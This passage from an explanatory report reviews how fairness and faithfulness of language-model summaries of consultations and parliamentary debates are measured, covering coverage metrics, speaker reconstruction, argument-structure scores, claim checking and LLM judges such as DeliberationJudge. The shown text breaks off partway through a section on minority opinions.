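The larger test covered thirteen models and five datasets of reviews, tweets and news. Gemma 2 27B had the best overall score on Equal Coverage and Llama 2 70B on Coverage Parity. Claude 3 Sonnet had the best average across the two measures, and Li and colleagues call it the fairest. The direction of the slant depended on the kind of text, which matters more for a government than the rankings. All thirteen models overrepresented left-leaning political tweets, while ten overrepresented right-leaning news articles. All thirteen also favoured supporters of a position in tweets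 and opponents in news. A department therefore can't rely on a model's reputation for leaning one way, and needs to test it on consultation responses.

Most of the models whose results Li and colleagues broke down by the mix of reviews also overrepresented whichever side was in the majority. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) applied both measures to summaries written by AI search engines and found the largest slant in favour of longer sources. A similar slant in a consultation could favour organisations that send ten pages over people who write two lines.

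Equal Coverage has a serious weakness, because a summary that covered nobody would get a perfect score of zero. A baseline of sentences picked at random from the source scored better than all thirteen models on four of the five datasets, and tied with the best model on the fifth. This is probably because a random sentence matches few contributions on any side, so coverage is low for everyone and the gaps are small. *Answer Bubbles* reports average coverage next to Equal Coverage, and anyone who uses the measure should do the same.

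### What counts as a fair share

Whether the first or the second road-charge summary is fairer depends on what the reader needs. Giving each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it suits an official who will judge the balance of opinion from the text alone. But a writer can also state how many people hold each view, using figures or words like "most" and "a few", as Li and colleagues point out. Proportional space also favours organised campaigns that send many copies of the same response. The four campaigns behind most of the responses to the water consultation would get 96% of the summary, even if most of their supporters sent the same letter.

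*Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) traces the case for equal space to the idea that society should redress undeserved inequalities. Equal space suits a briefing on a few established positions, such as a referendum leaflet setting out the arguments for and against, where readers need to understand each case before anyone counts votes. However, the share each opinion gets depends heavily on who draws up the list of sides. If the council divided the opponents of the road charge into commuters and shopkeepers, their combined space would rise from a third to a half.

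An equal chance of coverage suits a reader who has to respond to arguments. US agencies that propose a rule must answer the significant comments they receive (*DOCKET*, 2026), and the comments and replies form the record that must support the final rule (*When Models Disagree*, 2026). To an agency, one well-founded objection can matter more than a thousand letters of support. Li and colleagues' standard also gives more space to a side that gives more distinct reasons. If the 30 opponents gave three different reasons, with ten people giving each, equal coverage would require three sentences on them and one on each of the other sides.

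The measure still doesn't guarantee that a lone objection will appear in the summary, because it averages over everyone on a side. An agency would also need to check individual contributions, or could use justified representation, a criterion from voting theory that protects any sufficiently large group whose members agree on something.

Readers also have no settled view of what makes a summary fair. Shandilya and colleagues showed six people summaries of 15 tweets with a known mix of authors. The readers could tell fair summaries from unfair ones, but on some topics their judgements matched how well the summary represented groups of authors, and on others how well it represented opinions. For most consultations, it makes sense to state the number of people on each side and use the prose for their arguments. Coverage is then the better test of the prose, and the numbers need a separate check.

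### Attempts to make summaries fairer

Asking for a fair summary can lower BUR but raise SOF. When Zhang and colleagues added their definition of fairness to GPT-3.5's instructions, BUR on the Claritin tweets fell from 51.1% to 47.5%, but SOF rose from 0.17 to 0.98, so the remaining shortfalls were less evenly split between the genders. On the election tweets, BUR fell from 72.7% to 67.0% and SOF rose from 0.54 to 1.03.

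*REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) prompts models to count the positive and negative reviews, then write "a balanced summary that accurately reflects the frequency of these opinions". That wording combines two standards, since a balanced summary of six positive reviews and two negative ones could give both sides equal space or give the positive side three times as much.

On its own, the counting step made product-review summaries less fair by BUR for four of the five models. It worked better with an instruction to think step by step:

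| Model | BUR with step-by-step instruction | With counting added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.2% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.2% | 55.6% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, skipped the counting in an example the researchers examined. The gains came mainly from lopsided sets of reviews, where the two standards differ.

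The results for political tweets raise doubts about the measure. With a plain prompt, BUR was between 66.4% and 66.7% for all five models. Two-thirds of the sets of tweets were lopsided, with a 75–25 split, and one-third were balanced. BUR would therefore be about 66.7% if the software judged every summary to be about half and half, because the lopsided sets would fail and the balanced ones would pass. UER would be 8.3 if every estimate were exactly half and half, and the reported values were close to that, between 8.6 and 8.8. The models may have given both parties equal space whatever the source contained, or BARTScore may have been unable to tell the two parties' tweets apart. If BARTScore couldn't tell them apart, small improvements on this dataset mean very little.

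Training has produced larger gains. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) introduces a method called FairPO. A model writes three summaries: one of the full source, one with a tenth of the documents removed from the most overrepresented side, and one with a tenth removed from the most underrepresented side. Training then teaches the model to prefer the summary with the best Equal Coverage, with extra weight on examples that counteract its overall slant. For Llama 3.1 8B, FairPO reduced the consistent slant by more than half (Coverage Parity improved from 1.30 to 0.50) but the unevenness within individual summaries by only about an eighth (Equal Coverage improved from 5.14 to 4.53). Both scores are multiplied by 100.

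A model trained on a measure will usually do better on that measure, so human judgements are more informative. Crowd workers compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 and the one from a more standard training method fairer in nine. Prompting for fairness also improved both scores but could badly damage the text. For Gemma 2, an automated judge preferred the original summaries on fluency, relevance and factual accuracy by margins of 43 to 51 percentage points.

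Improving one kind of fairness can also worsen another. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 open models on news articles from left, right and centre, and scored the summaries on five measures, including equal and proportional shares. No model family did well on all five, and medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest. Prompts meant to reduce bias made the summaries mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles, and barely changed how faithfully the summaries preserved the articles' attitudes towards them.

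Another approach uses an algorithm, rather than the model that writes the summary, to balance the opinions. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) first record what each film critic thought of aspects such as the plot and the acting. An algorithm then finds the overall verdict that differs least from the critics' combined opinions, and the model only puts it into words. With this method, weaker models handled disagreement about as well as stronger ones, but they did much worse when they had to weigh the reviews themselves.

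The choice of algorithm still determines whether the verdict reflects minority views. If the algorithm picks the verdict with the smallest total distance from everyone's views, the verdict on the road charge is simply support, because that differs from 40 people's views and any other verdict differs from more. CAT and Consult also determine the balance of opinion before anyone writes the report, but their tables keep a separate count for each theme.

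### Errors that don't change the score

A summary can score well on all these measures and still have most of the faults in the road-charge examples. If it says that supporters "recognised" the benefits while opponents "complained" about the cost, the shares and the coverage stay much the same. Wrong counts can also go undetected, because a single response can't show how many other people agree with it. Li and colleagues remove phrases that report who said something before they calculate coverage, so the score would hardly change if the summary attributed the opponents' worry about cost to the supporters.

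Invented reasons can even improve the score. If the shares must add up to 100%, the software has to credit an invented sentence to some side, probably the one whose language it resembles. With Equal Coverage, the invented sentence matches nobody and lowers everyone's average. Adding three invented sentences to the first road-charge summary would lower its score from 0.28 to 0.14, making it look fairer.

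An evaluator can find only the differences that the labels capture. If 12 of the 60 supporters would accept the charge only with later buses, a summary that drops their condition can still show the right share of "supporters". Labels can also mark types of claim instead of sides. *DOCKET* used such labels to compare comments written by language models with comments written by people. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the people's, while personal experience made up 0.8% and 5.8%. A summary with the same tendency could represent each side in proportion and still leave out most of what people said about their own lives.

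The software that assigns the labels also makes mistakes. If it mislabels one sentence in six at random, a completely one-sided summary will appear to give the other side 17% of the space, which hides part of the slant. If the mistakes mostly favour one side, the score will show a slant that doesn't exist. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi label every article by its publisher's general leaning, so a left-wing column in a right-wing newspaper counts as right-wing. They also treat a classifier's confidence that a summary is left-leaning as the share of the summary that is left-leaning, although that confidence can be 90% for a text only slightly left of centre.

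Li and colleagues recalculated their scores with different entailment models and found that the rankings of language models mostly agreed. The exception was Coverage Parity on political tweets, the measure and text most relevant to political bias. Rankings from two of the entailment models had a correlation of −0.13 in that case, so a language model that looked fair under one could easily look slanted under the other.

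An evaluator can test the software before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues built artificial summaries from real tweets, some with only men's tweets and others matching the mix in the source, and checked that the unfair ones scored clearly worse. A department could do the same with old consultation responses, using several known mixes such as 50–50, 60–40 and 75–25. If the software can't distinguish these mixes, it won't detect a slant of that size in a real summary.

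## Testing whether each speaker's view survives in the summary

A summary can represent every side in proportion and still swap the views of two speakers. This error is serious in a summary of a parliamentary debate, where voters may want to know what their own representative said, or in a consultation report that names organisations. An evaluator has to check the summary speaker by speaker to find it, which the most common automatic scores don't do.

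### Scores that compare words

ROUGE counts the words, or short runs of words, that a summary shares with a reference text. The reference is usually a summary that a person wrote, but it can also be the source itself. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n\text{ recall} = \frac{\text{runs of } n \text{ words in the reference that the summary repeats}}{\text{all runs of } n \text{ words in the reference}}$$

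Suppose the reference is "Patel supports the charge. Jones opposes the charge."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Jones supports the charge. Patel opposes the charge." | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| "Patel wants drivers to pay, and Jones does not." | 0.25 | 0 |

The first summary is wrong about both councillors and the second is right about both, but ROUGE strongly prefers the first.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the words are. The software pairs every word of the reference *x* with the most similar word of the summary *y*, and then does the same in the other direction:

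$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(x_i, y_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(x_i, y_j)$$

Recall (*R*) measures how much of the reference the summary covers, precision (*P*) measures how much of the summary is also in the reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

BERTScore can recognise "fee" as a match for "charge", but it has trouble with opposites. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) explains that words like "happiness" and "anger" tend to appear in similar contexts, so a model that learns from context gives them similar numbers. In *FactSim*, Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026) compared several sentences with "The car is fast". "The car is slow" scored 0.94, slightly more than "The car is quick" at 0.93. "The car is not fast" scored 0.90, slightly more than "The car is not slow" at 0.88. They used a small,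 old embedding model, and a newer one might do better. In its original evaluation, *BERTScore* (2019) also handled sentences whose words had swapped places better than other measures did.

BERTScore can rate a debate summary that misattributes speakers' positions above an accurate one. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, made up a short debate and used BERTScore to score two summaries of it. A legitimate paraphrase scored 0.62, while a summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.72. The swapped summary contains the right words next to the wrong names, and BERTScore gives very little weight to which name goes with which position.

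### Reconstructing each speech from the summary

Their alternative tests what a reader could learn about each speaker from the summary alone. A second model receives the summary and a speaker's name, and lists the issue, position, argument and proposal that the summary attributes to that speaker. The software scores how closely this reconstruction matches the original speech. If the summary has swapped Patel's views with Jones's, the reconstruction for Patel should match Patel's speech less well. The evaluator can average the scores over all speakers to judge the summary, or compare them between speakers to look for bias.

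The comparison still uses BERTScore, but its recall and precision are now easier to interpret. Low recall means the reconstruction is missing much of what the person said, which points to omission. Low precision means the reconstruction contains things the person didn't say, which points to misstatement.

If the summary never mentions a speaker, the reconstruction is empty. Cunningham and colleagues give it a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, since it contains nothing false. That precision of 1 can make a neglected group look accurately reported. Suppose a summary ignores five of a party's ten speakers and represents the other five with a precision of 0.6. The party's average precision is 0.8, higher than the 0.6 it would get if all ten speakers appeared with a precision of 0.6. An evaluator who wants to measure misstatement should calculate precision only for speakers who appear in the summary.

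Reconstruction correctly ranks the paraphrase of the invented debate above the reversal, but only by 0.56 to 0.50. It ensures that the software compares the right pair of texts, but BERTScore still drops very little when one text says the opposite of the other. High precision is therefore weak evidence that a summary has not reversed anyone's position. Recall is more trustworthy, because a missing speech lowers the score much more than a reversed one.

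The second model can also make mistakes. In a human check, 96% of the reconstructions were accurate. The researchers had four models reconstruct the same 147 speeches from seven summaries, and the scores from every pair of models correlated at 0.74 or higher. That is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of speeches, but the models could still disagree a lot about any one speaker. A model that recognises a well-known politician might fill gaps from memory. Replacing the names with labels like "Speaker 14" would prevent this.

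### Speaking order in the European Parliament

Cunningham, Cross and Greene applied the method to European Parliament debates. The first version of their study tested four models on 93 debates with 2,976 speeches. The revised version, from 2026, covers 50 debates, 1,242 speeches and 2,000 summaries by five models. The first version compared each reconstruction with a structured summary of the speech that the tested model had written, so an error in that summary could go unnoticed. The revised version compares reconstructions with the speeches themselves.

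To measure the effect of speaking order, they fitted a regression in which *x* runs from 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last, and *μ* is the expected BERTScore, which they call fidelity:

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2$$

The squared term lets the curve dip in the middle. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first version, the coefficients were −0.700, −1.934 and 1.407. The right-hand side is −0.700 for the first speaker, which gives a fidelity of 0.33, and about −1.32 for a speaker in the middle, which gives 0.21.

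The regression has further terms for the way the model produced the summary. In the default method, the model reads all the material at once. A second method adds the instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". The hierarchical method first summarises all the issues together, then all the positions, arguments and proposals, and merges the results. The table shows the fidelity that the published coefficients imply for the first, middle and last speakers:

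| Model | Default | Equal-attention instruction | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.37, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.26, 0.20, 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.29, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12, 0.08, 0.22 | 0.11, 0.08, 0.20 | 0.13, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15, 0.08, 0.32 | 0.16, 0.09, 0.33 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.12 |

By default, the two larger models favoured early speakers and the two smaller ones favoured late speakers. Mistral and Phi-4 completely ignored many middle speakers. Their actual default averages were 0.07 and 0.10, lower than most of the fitted values, probably because this kind of regression represents scores of exactly zero poorly.

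The instruction had no effect on the smaller models. With it, Claude covered early speakers more fully, which widened the gap between them and later speakers. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception. Its fidelity for middle speakers rose from 0.20 to 0.29, but its fidelity for the last speakers rose much less. The instruction may fail because it only describes the desired result, and the model still has to find and weigh as many as 70 speeches in a single pass.

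Hierarchical summarisation works better, perhaps because each step handles a shorter, more uniform text. In the revised version, it was the only method that flattened the order effect in all five models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients imply fidelity of 0.46, 0.17 and 0.22 for early, middle and late speakers by default, and 0.38, 0.26 and 0.28 with the hierarchical method. Middle speakers gained a lot, and early speakers lost some of their advantage. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first version, the gap narrowed only because early speakers' scores fell. Evaluators should therefore check whether the neglected speakers' scores improve, as well as whether the gap shrinks.

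Early speakers may also deserve more space. European Parliament debates usually open with the member responsible for the report and the spokespeople for the political groups, who tend to speak for longer and make the main arguments. This could explain part of the larger models' preference, but not why Mistral and Phi-4 favoured the end, or why the curve changed when the same model summarised the same speeches hierarchically.

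Private conversations provide similar evidence. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate summaries of 192 chats between a person and an AI assistant. About 30% of the summaries left out at least one turn, usually from the middle of the chat.

### Language and party

In the revised study, all five models summarised speakers less faithfully if they spoke a lower-resource language, meaning one with less text for models to learn from. This difference was smaller than the effect of speaking order, but hierarchical summarisation didn't remove it. It also appeared when the models worked from the Parliament's official translations, which suggests that translation by the summarising model isn't the only cause.

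The measure itself may also cause some of the penalty. The reconstructions are in English and the original speeches are in many languages, so a multilingual embedding model has to compare them. If it matches English with French better than English with Maltese, a French speaker will score higher than a Maltese speaker even when both summaries are perfect. To check for this, an evaluator could score the official English translation of each speech against the original. If the French translations averaged 0.80 and the Maltese ones 0.70, a gap of that size between French and Maltese speakers would come from the embedding model rather than from the summaries.

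Most of the models also represented speeches from left-of-centre groups more completely than speeches from other groups. In the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest differences between groups. It represented The Left most faithfully, and the largest gap was between The Left and Identity and Democracy, a right-wing nationalist group. In the revised version, left-of-centre groups had an advantage in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what their members said. Precision is hard to interpret here because the rule for empty reconstructions gives a higher average to groups whose speeches the summaries omit more often.

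For Phi-4, the difference appeared only with hierarchical summaries. The regression held speaking order constant, but statistical control can't show how a model would represent speakers it leaves out. Suppose a model ignores 80% of speakers because of when they spoke, and represents the rest with a fidelity of 0.30 if they are on the left and 0.20 if they are on the right. The averages are 0.06 and 0.04, a gap that noise could easily hide. If the model stops ignoring speakers, the gap grows to 0.10. Fixing one bias can therefore expose another, so an evaluator should repeat the party comparison after changing the method.

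These results don't prove that the models favour left-wing opinions, because the party regression controls for speaking order but not for the length, style or language of the speeches. A two-minute speech contains more to recover than a one-minute one, so a single sentence in the summary gives it lower recall. If The Left's members made shorter speeches or built them around one clear demand, they would score higher even with a neutral summariser. Language is a less likely explanation for Identity and Democracy's low scores, because most of its members came from Italy, France and Germany.

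Length and language would be easy to add to the regression. Style is harder to measure, but a swap test, which changes only the side a text takes, would control for it more directly.

### Comparing the arguments for and against

Voters may care less about individual speakers than about how contested a proposal was. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) compares the structure of the arguments in a debate with the structure in its summary. A model classifies pairs of statements by whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. These relations form a network that connects arguments to the provisions under debate, either directly or through other arguments.

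Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5 and each argument with 0.2. If a provision has direct supporters with strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, their combined support is *S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…. The combined attack *A* is calculated the same way from the strengths of its direct attackers. The provision's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5(*S* − *A*).

Suppose a debate about the road charge contains two arguments for it and four against, and none of them refers to another. *S* is 0.36, *A* is 0.59 and the charge has a strength of 0.38. If a summary keeps both arguments for the charge but only one against, the strength rises to 0.58. The five measures would show the following:

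| Measure | What it checks | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument relevance | Share of arguments that connect to a provision | 1 in both texts |
| Pro-con ratio | Share of a provision's arguments that favour it | Rises from 0.33 to 0.67 |
| D-preferability consistency | Whether the provision could belong to a set of compatible arguments that answers every attack | No in both texts, so consistent |
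| Balance consistency | Whether a provision with net support or net opposition keeps it | Fails |
| ε-accuracy | Whether the strength stays within a set margin, here 0.1 | Fails |

The researchers tried this on summaries of two debates by Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. The last two rows give the share of provisions that passed:

| | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
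|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Average pro-con ratio | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Balance consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| ε-accuracy | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Argument relevance was at least 0.93 in every case. D-preferability consistency was always 1, but only because no provision met the condition in any of the texts. The average pro-con ratios in the debates themselves were 0.53 and 0.50, so Haiku tilted both debates towards the supporters, while Sonnet came close to the debates' own averages. BERTScore did not distinguish between the two models.

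The poor results for balance and strength are harder to interpret, because the formula scores long and short texts differently. Suppose a debate has 30 direct arguments for a provision and 15 against. Combined support and combined attack are both close to 1, and the provision's strength is 0.52. A summary with six arguments for and three against keeps the two-to-one ratio, but the strength rises to 0.62, so the summary fails ε-accuracy.

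The method also lets arguments in a summary support each other in a circle, while arguments in the debate can support only earlier ones. Under the formula, two arguments that support each other approach a strength of 1. If only one supports the other, their strengths are 0.2 and 0.36. A provision with full support and one attack of strength 0.2 gets exactly 0.90, which is Haiku's score for four of the seven provisions with reported strengths. Some of the one-sidedness may therefore come from the formula.

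The researchers also describe one provision in detail, a call to continue the EU's "Better Regulation" programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary had three direct arguments for the provision and one against, while Sonnet's had five for and six against. Haiku did leave out opposition that Sonnet reported, but some of the links look doubtful. For example, one statement that the model counted as support for Better Regulation was that isolation is not an option and the EU must ensure growth.

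People also find these links hard to judge. Coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments and agreed on 76.6%, with kappas from 0.30 to 0.54. Claude Haiku 4.5, chosen partly for its low cost, matched the final labels 68% of the time. The pro-con ratio is the most useful of the five measures for now, if somebody checks a sample of the links. It is best reported separately for each provision, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

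### Checking a summary claim by claim

A more direct way to find misstatements is to split the summary into short factual claims and check whether the source supports each one. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks models on how well they do this check, using claims labelled by people. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims the model accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

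Hobbs and Hinson (2026), who built one of the best systems, report in *GauntletScore* that these systems averaged about 79.5% in November 2026. The two datasets closest to a debate or consultation are summaries of broadcast interviews, where the leading systems scored between 72% and 75%, and summaries of council meetings, where they scored between 80% and 84%.

Such a checker produces many false alarms when most of a summary's claims are supported. Two of the models that Hobbs and Hinson tested each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 5 of a summary's 100 claims are unsupported, a checker with those rates would flag about three of them, along with about ten supported claims. A person could review the 13 flagged claims quickly, but the other two unsupported claims would remain in the summary.

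Accuracy also depends on the kind of error. Ramnath and colleagues asked models to find specific faults in their chat summaries:

| Fault | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a statement to the wrong speaker | 71% | 73% |
| Changes the meaning of what a speaker said | 55% | 52% |
| Presents a speaker's statement as a fact | 78% | 57% |

These figures are again balanced accuracy, so both models did little better than chance on changed meanings. The annotators judged that category strictly, which may explain part of the result. But the chats had only two speakers, and attribution would probably be harder in a debate with 50. The last fault resembles the slanted wording in the road-charge example, where supporters "recognised" that the charge would cut traffic.

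The total score depends on how the software splits the text into claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), the average number of claims extracted per article ranged from 14 to 22, depending on the model, so one false claim could be 7% of the total or less than 5%. Repeating a check can also change the score. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports that a second run changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts and moved the totals by up to four percentage points. To compare two summarising tools, an evaluator therefore needs to use the same extraction model for both and repeat the check several times.

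Checking a summary's claims against the source doesn't reveal omissions, so the evaluator also has to extract claims from the source and look for them in the summary. Anghinoni and Sanchez do both for product reviews. They reduce each claim to a pair such as "car, fast" and match the pairs by similarity. A point that several reviewers make counts several times towards coverage. But "car, fast" has a similarity of 0.76 to "car, slow", not far below its similarity of 0.84 to "car, quick". The pairs also don't record who made each claim, which matters much more in a debate than in product reviews.

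The evaluator has to check claims about numbers, such as "most respondents supported the charge", against a count. For other claims, the evaluator must first find the relevant passage among thousands of responses. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a tool for the EU's consultation on its Digital Fairness Act. The tool stores the exact passages behind each topic it finds in a submission, so the evaluator has only a few sentences to read.

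An evaluator can combine claim checking with the idea behind reconstruction. For the claim "Jones opposes the charge", the checker would receive only Jones's speech and decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. If the summary has swapped Jones's and Patel's views, Jones's speech contradicts the claim, and the checker can find the error without searching the rest of the debate. Because models are poor at spotting changed meanings, a person should read a random sample of the claims that the checker accepts.

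## Language models as judges of summaries

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so many evaluators use an automated judge instead. The judge that matched CAT's themes to human ones only had to decide whether two themes made the same point. Judging a whole summary is harder, because readers disagree about what makes one representative or neutral.

### What a judge sees and how it answers

A judge can find only the faults visible in the text it receives. If it receives only a summary of the road-charge consultation, it may flag that supporters "recognised" something while opponents "complained", but it can't determine that ten people wanted a charge per mile. If it also receives one person's response, it can check whether that person's view appears in the summary. To check a phrase like "many others opposed it", it needs all the responses or a reliable count. A judge that reads thousands of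 responses at once may miss the same ones the summarising model missed.

A rubric is a judge's written criteria. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used models to judge encyclopedia articles, splits neutrality into eight requirements, such as presenting significant viewpoints proportionately and distinguishing facts from opinions. Its scale runs from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor", so a score shows which side an article favours. Many rubrics don't record the direction of bias. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a model rates summaries from 1 to 5 for political neutrality, so a summary that favours supporters of the road charge and one that favours opponents could both get a 2.

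A judge can either rate one summary at a time or choose the better of two. Comparison is more sensitive, since it can separate two summaries that would both get a 4. But the judge would still prefer one even if both left out the charge per mile.

To validate a judge, the evaluator has people score the same summaries. For ratings, the usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the judge's scores rise and fall exactly in line with people's and 0 if there is no linear relationship. But it is a poor test for bias. Suppose a judge gives the same ratings as people, except half a point lower whenever it compares the summary with an opponent's response. If 30% of the responses come from opponents, and people's ratings have a standard deviation of one point and the same average on both sides, the correlation is still 0.97. Comparing the judge's average error for each side would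 reveal the bias.

For comparisons, evaluators usually report raw agreement, which has the weakness described earlier for human coders. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between pairs of chatbot answers, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Results on one benchmark also poorly predicted results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers. A department therefore needs to validate its judge on summaries of consultations, and one large dataset contains something close to these.

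### DeliberationBank

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DeliberationBank in three stages. They first asked ten questions, each to a different group of 300 people in the US, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five questions had two clear sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

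Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The sets of opinions varied in size, and each model summarised every set three times.

In the last stage, 4,500 new participants, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

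| Dimension | What the participant rated |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | How far the summary represents the participant's own perspective |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it gives |
| Neutrality | Whether it presents a neutral and balanced view of the issue |
| Policy approval | Whether the participant would approve of policymakers using it |

Each participant also compared the summary with another one on the same dimensions.

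The raters had not contributed opinions to the summaries, so a faithful summary of ten opinions could leave out a rater's view simply because none of the ten people held it. A low representativeness score can help teach a judge to recognise whether a given opinion appears in a text, but it doesn't show that the summary was at fault. The raters also judged neutrality without reading the opinions behind the summary. Someone who sees only the road-charge summary with distorted prevalence, where "many" people support the charge and "many others" oppose it, might well call it balanced.

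### How closely judges matched people

Zhu and colleagues set aside 900 of the 4,500 sets of ratings and comparisons and had general-purpose models score the same material. Each model received the question, the participant's opinion and the summaries. No model's scores correlated above 0.4 with people's on any dimension. In the rating task, the better models reached about 0.30 to 0.35 on representativeness and policy approval. Correlations were mostly lower in the comparison task but reached about 0.37 on informativeness.

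The researchers then used the other 3,600 sets to train DeliberationJudge, a version of the small language model DeBERTa that outputs four scores instead of text. Its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 0.20 is an average over all four dimensions, while the earlier figures of 0.30 to 0.35 cover only the two on which general models did best. A model that scored 0.33 on those two and 0.07 on the others would average 0.20.

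General models did better when their instructions included a few examples of human ratings. With five examples, GPT-5 reached a Pearson correlation of 0.42 on representativeness. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings:

| Dimension | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three examples | GPT-5, five examples | DeliberationJudge | DeliberationJudge on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
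| Informativeness | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Neutrality | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Policy approval | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The last column matters most to a government, because it covers questions that were not in the training data, as a consultation on a road charge would be. Zhu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with two such questions, on phones in schools and on flexible work, and most of DeliberationJudge's advantage disappeared. They did not test the general models this way, so it isn't clear which judge would do better on a new question.

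One reason for the fall may be that the original test was too easy. The researchers appear to have split the individual annotations at random. If so, with six raters per summary, nearly every summary in the test would also have been in the training data with other people's ratings. DeliberationJudge could have learned which of these summaries people tended to like, which wouldn't help it rate new ones.

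The correlation of 0.48 is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how well one person could predict another's ratings. Each item combines a summary with one participant's opinion, and only that participant rated it. If the ratings of two people who rated the same items would have a correlation of *r*, then even a judge that always gave the average rating of a large crowd could reach a correlation of only √*r* with one person's ratings. That ceiling is 0.50 if *r* is 0.25, which would make DeliberationJudge almost perfect, but 0.80 if *r* is 0.64, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. To estimate *r*, an evaluator could show several people the same written opinion and summary, and ask each of them how well the summary represents the opinion.

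A judge that is unreliable about single items can still rank models correctly, because averaging over many items reduces random error. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared how people and DeliberationJudge ranked the five summarising models. The rank correlation was 0.70 on the average score, and between 0.60 and 1.00 on the four dimensions. This is weak evidence because there were only five models. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 would give a correlation of 0.70 or more, so a random ranking would do as well about 12% of the time. DeliberationJudge was also trained on summaries by the same five models.

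The judge's main practical advantage is speed. It took about 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the general models took more than eight seconds. At those rates, comparing one summary with each of 5,000 responses would take the judge about two and a half minutes and most of the general models more than 11 hours. An evaluator could shorten the 11 hours by running many requests at once.

Zhu and colleagues used it to score 18 models. GPT-5 mini came first with 0.622 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B last with 0.550, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.125 corresponds to one point on the raters' five-point scale. Neutrality scores differed by only about 0.02, or a sixth of a point. This could mean that all 18 models write equally neutral summaries, or that the judge can't recognise slanted wording. An evaluator could test this by rewriting a few summaries with slanted verbs like "recognised" and "complained"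 and checking whether their neutrality scores fall.

### Whether summaries neglect minority opinions

For each of two questions, on US tariffs and on how AI had changed people's lives, Zhu and colleagues collected another 1,000 opinions and tested whether summaries represented minorities less well. They defined a minority in two ways.

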